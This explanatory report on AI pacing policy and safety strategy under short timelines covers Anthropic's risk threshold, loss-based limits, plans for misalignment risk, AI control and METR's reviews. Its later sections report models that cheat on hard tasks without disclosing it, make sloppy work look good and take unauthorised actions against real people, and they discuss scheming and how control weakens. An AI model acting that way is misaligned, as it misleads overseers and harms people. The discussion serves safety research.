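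Companies sometimes stop when their own systems misbehave. According to Parrack, forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If steadier work would have avoided those interruptions, pacing may slow development less than it seems to. But these responses came after incidents, and a company cannot respond in the same way to a takeover.

### Anthropic's threshold

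Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress, whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company can face legal action for misleading investors, so the statement carries more weight than a blog post would.

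Meeting the threshold does not stop development. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a system that relies largely on published risk reports and outside review. *Time* reported then that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the filing. The company's chief executive called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026).

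Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. States could still go further in most areas, and companies that obey the law would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees about the states and liability. But he thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to lead the industry on safety, the company also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

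### Deciding what to limit

Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree on limits based partly on this loss, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, on which lower is better, and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he thought loss alone would make a poor limit, mainly because it does not reflect what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his examples, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index of capability.

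| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Companies could also alter a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. Worse, a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to advance.

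Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California uses that threshold to define a frontier model. A rule that covered only models above that threshold could miss some of the most capable ones, and better algorithms will make the problem worse.

Anthropic proposes combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also proposes sharing data with OpenAI and others. A combination would be harder to game than loss, but also harder to turn into a legal limit. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with its assumptions about the AECI, and a company near a legal limit would argue for whichever assumptions put it below the limit.

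### Where the US government stands

The strictest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanded a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

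President Trump's position has moved back and forth. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the accord with the AI companies. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

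These statements leave room for voluntary audits and perhaps for dealing with China, since the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. They make a mandatory pause unlikely unless something changes the president's mind. Congress could not quickly impose one without his support. The Sanders bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if a new bill moved as fast as California's, it would not take effect until January 2028.

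## Safety research and control under a short timeline

New American AI laws are unlikely to take effect before 2028. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, people will have to rely mainly on safeguards that companies already have or can finish within months. On this timeline, a partial safeguard that a company can install next spring may be worth more than a complete solution that needs ten years of research.

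### What each line of work could deliver

The table compares seven lines of technical work. Foundational theory is the search for methods that would keep an AI aligned however capable it became. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, and training signals are the scores used to reward a model during training. The lead times for evaluation and security are based on some evidence, but the others are rough guesses.

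| Line of work | Lead time | By late 2027 | If AI arrives in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational theory | Five years or more | Partial results that AI researchers could take up | The best chance of a solution that holds for superintelligence |
| Interpretability | Usable now as one check; years for more | Can reveal some misalignment but not rule it out | Perhaps reliable inspection, if the methods suit later models |
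| Better training signals | Months | Less cheating in the next few generations of models | Little, unless they extend to work that people cannot judge |
| Evaluation | About three months per assessment | Some warning of dangerous capabilities | Experienced evaluators, but the tests need constant replacement |
| Security of model weights | Months for basic measures; over two or three years for the strictest | Protection against weaker attackers | Protection against hostile states, if the work starts early |
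| Control | Months to a year or so | Limits on the harm from AI near the level of top researchers | Time for other work, but little protection against superintelligence |
| AI doing alignment research | Depends on when AI is good enough | Faster engineering, and much more if a SAR arrives | Possibly most of the research, if people can trust it |

The figure for evaluation comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR began the assessment in February and published the results in May. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that repeating such company-wide assessments looked much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is released. But good tests quickly become too easy. That June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not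 establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

Better training signals also help in the near term. A model rewarded for passing a flawed test may learn to cheat on it, so developers repair the tests and build better graders. According to Patel, Paul Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models. That period may be short, since three generations would take less than eight months if they came as close together as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did.

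Interpretability is better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

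This limits what companies can learn by testing a model and retraining it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model several times during training. If warning signs appear, Anthropic would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. The hypothesis is that on short timelines the warning signs will probably disappear after a few rounds, and the resulting model will then very likely be aligned.

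Suppose that 30% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and that the audits catch 60% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the aligned ones. About 15% of the models that pass would then be misaligned, half the original rate. That is a useful reduction, but it would be smaller if retraining taught models to hide the signs of misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. He thought alignment would be trivial if developers only had to train away faults they could easily detect.

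### Two plans for a short timeline

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, asked in January 2025 what advice he would give a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept no more than a three-month delay. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, set two minimum goals:

- By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company's security must reach at least level 4 of the five in RAND's 2024 study. That is roughly enough to stop most routine operations by the most capable states.
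- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, meaning that it must not secretly pursue goals of its own without being caught or stopped.

Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would be limited to improved versions of their existing tools. His top priorities were monitoring, control, evaluation, security, a better understanding of scheming, and keeping models' written reasoning readable. For reasoning that people could follow, he would have accepted twice the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He put interpretability and other fundamental research in a lower tier because he considered solving the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet".

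Critics replied that the plan left out governments and overstated how much of it was strictly necessary. Hobbhahn agreed that omitting a measure would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, but he thought it would leave more risk than humanity should take.

Hobbhahn's technical forecast has held up well. He expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person about a work week. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly seven hours. He was also right to expect no major treaty or sweeping American law. Security has gone less well. Hobbhahn thought a company probably could not implement everything required for level 5 security within two or three years, and that some measures would be in place only if the company started on them well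 before they seemed urgent. Almost two years later, Christiano still considers the leading companies too easy to steal from, so he wants them to pause until their secrets are safe.

In October 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will they require.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
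| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | None, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore lower the overall risk by about 0.7 points. He still thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

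The situation in December 2026 is probably somewhere between those two plans. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A in detail in its scenario where superintelligence is delayed to 2040, but no government has adopted the plan. The White House accord is voluntary and gains no time. Plan C has become harder in one respect, because the leading American companies are nearly level with each other. The American lead of four to eight months over China is long enough for Plan C, but one company cannot use it alone while its domestic rivals keep going.

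Hobbhahn and Greenblatt both rank safeguards that a company can use soon above complete solutions. Under the expected-value rule, a solution that arrives too late removes no risk unless someone can use it unfinished. They also aim to get safe and useful work out of the first AI able to do alignment research, which is a more modest target than aligning superintelligence. If that succeeds, the AI might help people align superintelligence.

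### Control as a stopgap

Researchers do not know how to confirm that a highly capable model is aligned. In control research, they assume that the model might be scheming and study whether a company could still use it without a catastrophe. Similarly, a bank can require two people to approve a large transfer without knowing which employees are honest. So control, unlike a full solution to alignment, can begin with the models that companies already have. Hobbhahn wanted about a hundred times as much of this work as researchers were then doing, and wanted companies to apply it to their most advanced systems.

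Safeguards slow work down and require more computing power and human attention. If they slowed a company's research by 30% and its closest rival used none, the company would lose 3.6 months of its lead each year. At that rate, a two-month lead would last less than seven months, and a nine-month lead would last two and a half years. A company with a small lead will be tempted to drop the most demanding safeguards first, even if those matter most.

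Researchers expect control to weaken as models improve. People have to understand an AI's work well enough to notice when something is wrong, and a much more capable system could do things that nobody thought to guard against. Control also depends on security, since a company cannot restrain a stolen copy of its model.

AI control is most useful while AI is capable enough to contribute to alignment research but not yet far beyond its overseers. In a fast takeoff, this period could last months. If progress needs many more chips and much more data from the physical world, it could last years, and the same safeguards would give researchers far more time. A company might also treat working safeguards as permission to build a more capable model sooner, which would shorten this period.

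### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risk

So far, the limited ability of AI systems has probably done more to prevent a catastrophe than control or alignment. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

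In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

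The review was fairly light because METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The conclusion fits METR's earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also rested partly on the models' limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supported a rating of "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 but found several supporting arguments weak.

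If the 2027 forecasts are right, this reassurance will not last. A Superhuman AI Researcher would by definition be more useful to a company than the world's best researchers, so nobody could argue that it was too weak to sabotage research. Even without one, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about 26-fold between July 2026 and December 2027. At that rate, it would nearly double in the 97 days between the date the review's findings describe and the review's publication.

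Once limited capability no longer keeps the risk low, the case for safety has to rest on alignment or control. In October, METR found neither convincing enough. The incident in Britain is another reason for caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use, but a safety case built on alignment would still need to explain why the model attempted such actions.

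### Handing alignment research to AI

A short timeline makes it attractive to have AI do the alignment research. If AI made that research ten times as fast, the two to nine months in Plan C would produce the equivalent of 20 to 90 months of human work. Hobbhahn imagined compressing a century of safety research into less than a year. No one could hire and train enough researchers to match that pace before the end of 2027.

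How much AI speeds up safety research depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do themselves. If half of it needs human judgment, making the other half ten times as fast speeds up the whole by only 1.8 times. Two to nine months would then produce about four to sixteen months of work at the ordinary pace. The company would also have to use its AI for alignment research when it could use the same system to build a more capable successor.

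Using AI to help with alignment also has a circularity problem. People want help because they do not know how to align very capable AI, but they can safely accept an answer only if they trust the AI or can check its work. They can rely on checking for a mathematical proof, but it is harder to check a claim that a training method will still work on a system much more capable than any that exists. A misaligned AI might offer a flawed method on purpose, and an AI that merely sought approval might offer one that sounded convincing.

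A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* was hopeful that AI could help with alignment research, but still gave two reasons for people to do it in advance. AI might become catastrophically dangerous before it could solve alignment. It might also be worse at some parts of the work than at others, so human effort would remain important even when AI was doing most of it.

Results from 2026 support this concern. In April, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that often seemed to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. On very hard tasks in long runs, models often cheated without disclosing it, and other AI systems that continued the project often failed to report the cheating. Much alignment research consists of large, difficult tasks that are hard to check by program,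 so a company that automated it could get an impressive number of papers but few sound results.

AI's research judgment is also weak. On an open-ended research task in June, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The unhelpful evaluations that AI designed for METR in November point to the same weakness. METR's uplift pilot suggests that AI is much better at the engineering that surrounds such work. For now, AI can help safety researchers run far more experiments while people decide which ones to run and what the results mean.

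According to Patel, Christiano does not think that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Several approaches together could do better than one. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, any one was enough, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would work. Their failures are probably not independent, though, since a model that could deceive its graders might also deceive its auditors.

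Other researchers disagree more sharply. In a debate in August, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written by Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably lead to extinction, and therefore calls for aggressive policy. If this is right, faster research on those methods would not be enough, and control would be useful mainly for gaining time.

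### Keeping slow research and training funded

Even the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will not arrive before 2028, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If such AI arrives in the 2030s, a field that spent 2027 only on monitoring and control would have protected models that were by then obsolete and would be no closer to aligning their replacements.

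*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research may also help if AI comes early, because AI systems could continue it. Hobbhahn wondered whether some researchers should stop doing experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out. Writing good proposals and judging the results both require people who understand the problem deeply.

A successful pause would make slow research more valuable. Greenblatt's Plan A gains about ten years, but those years reduce risk only if researchers have useful work to do. People who campaign for a slowdown therefore have a reason to support theory and interpretability research now, even if they expect little from either by the end of 2027.

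Experienced people are scarcer than money. Suppose that training a newcomer takes a tenth of a senior researcher's time for two years, or 0.2 years of senior work, and that the newcomer then does half as much useful work as the senior researcher. If AI arrives at least two years after the training ends, the newcomer will have done the equivalent of at least one year of senior work. Even if the chance of that is only 35%, the expected return is at least 0.35 years, which is more than the 0.2 years spent on training.

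On these numbers, training is worth the time unless an hour of senior research in 2027 does more than about 1.75 times as much good as an hour of later research. That may well be true for someone who could help secure a leading company's model weights next year. A theorist whose own work needs five years would usually lose little by taking on a student.
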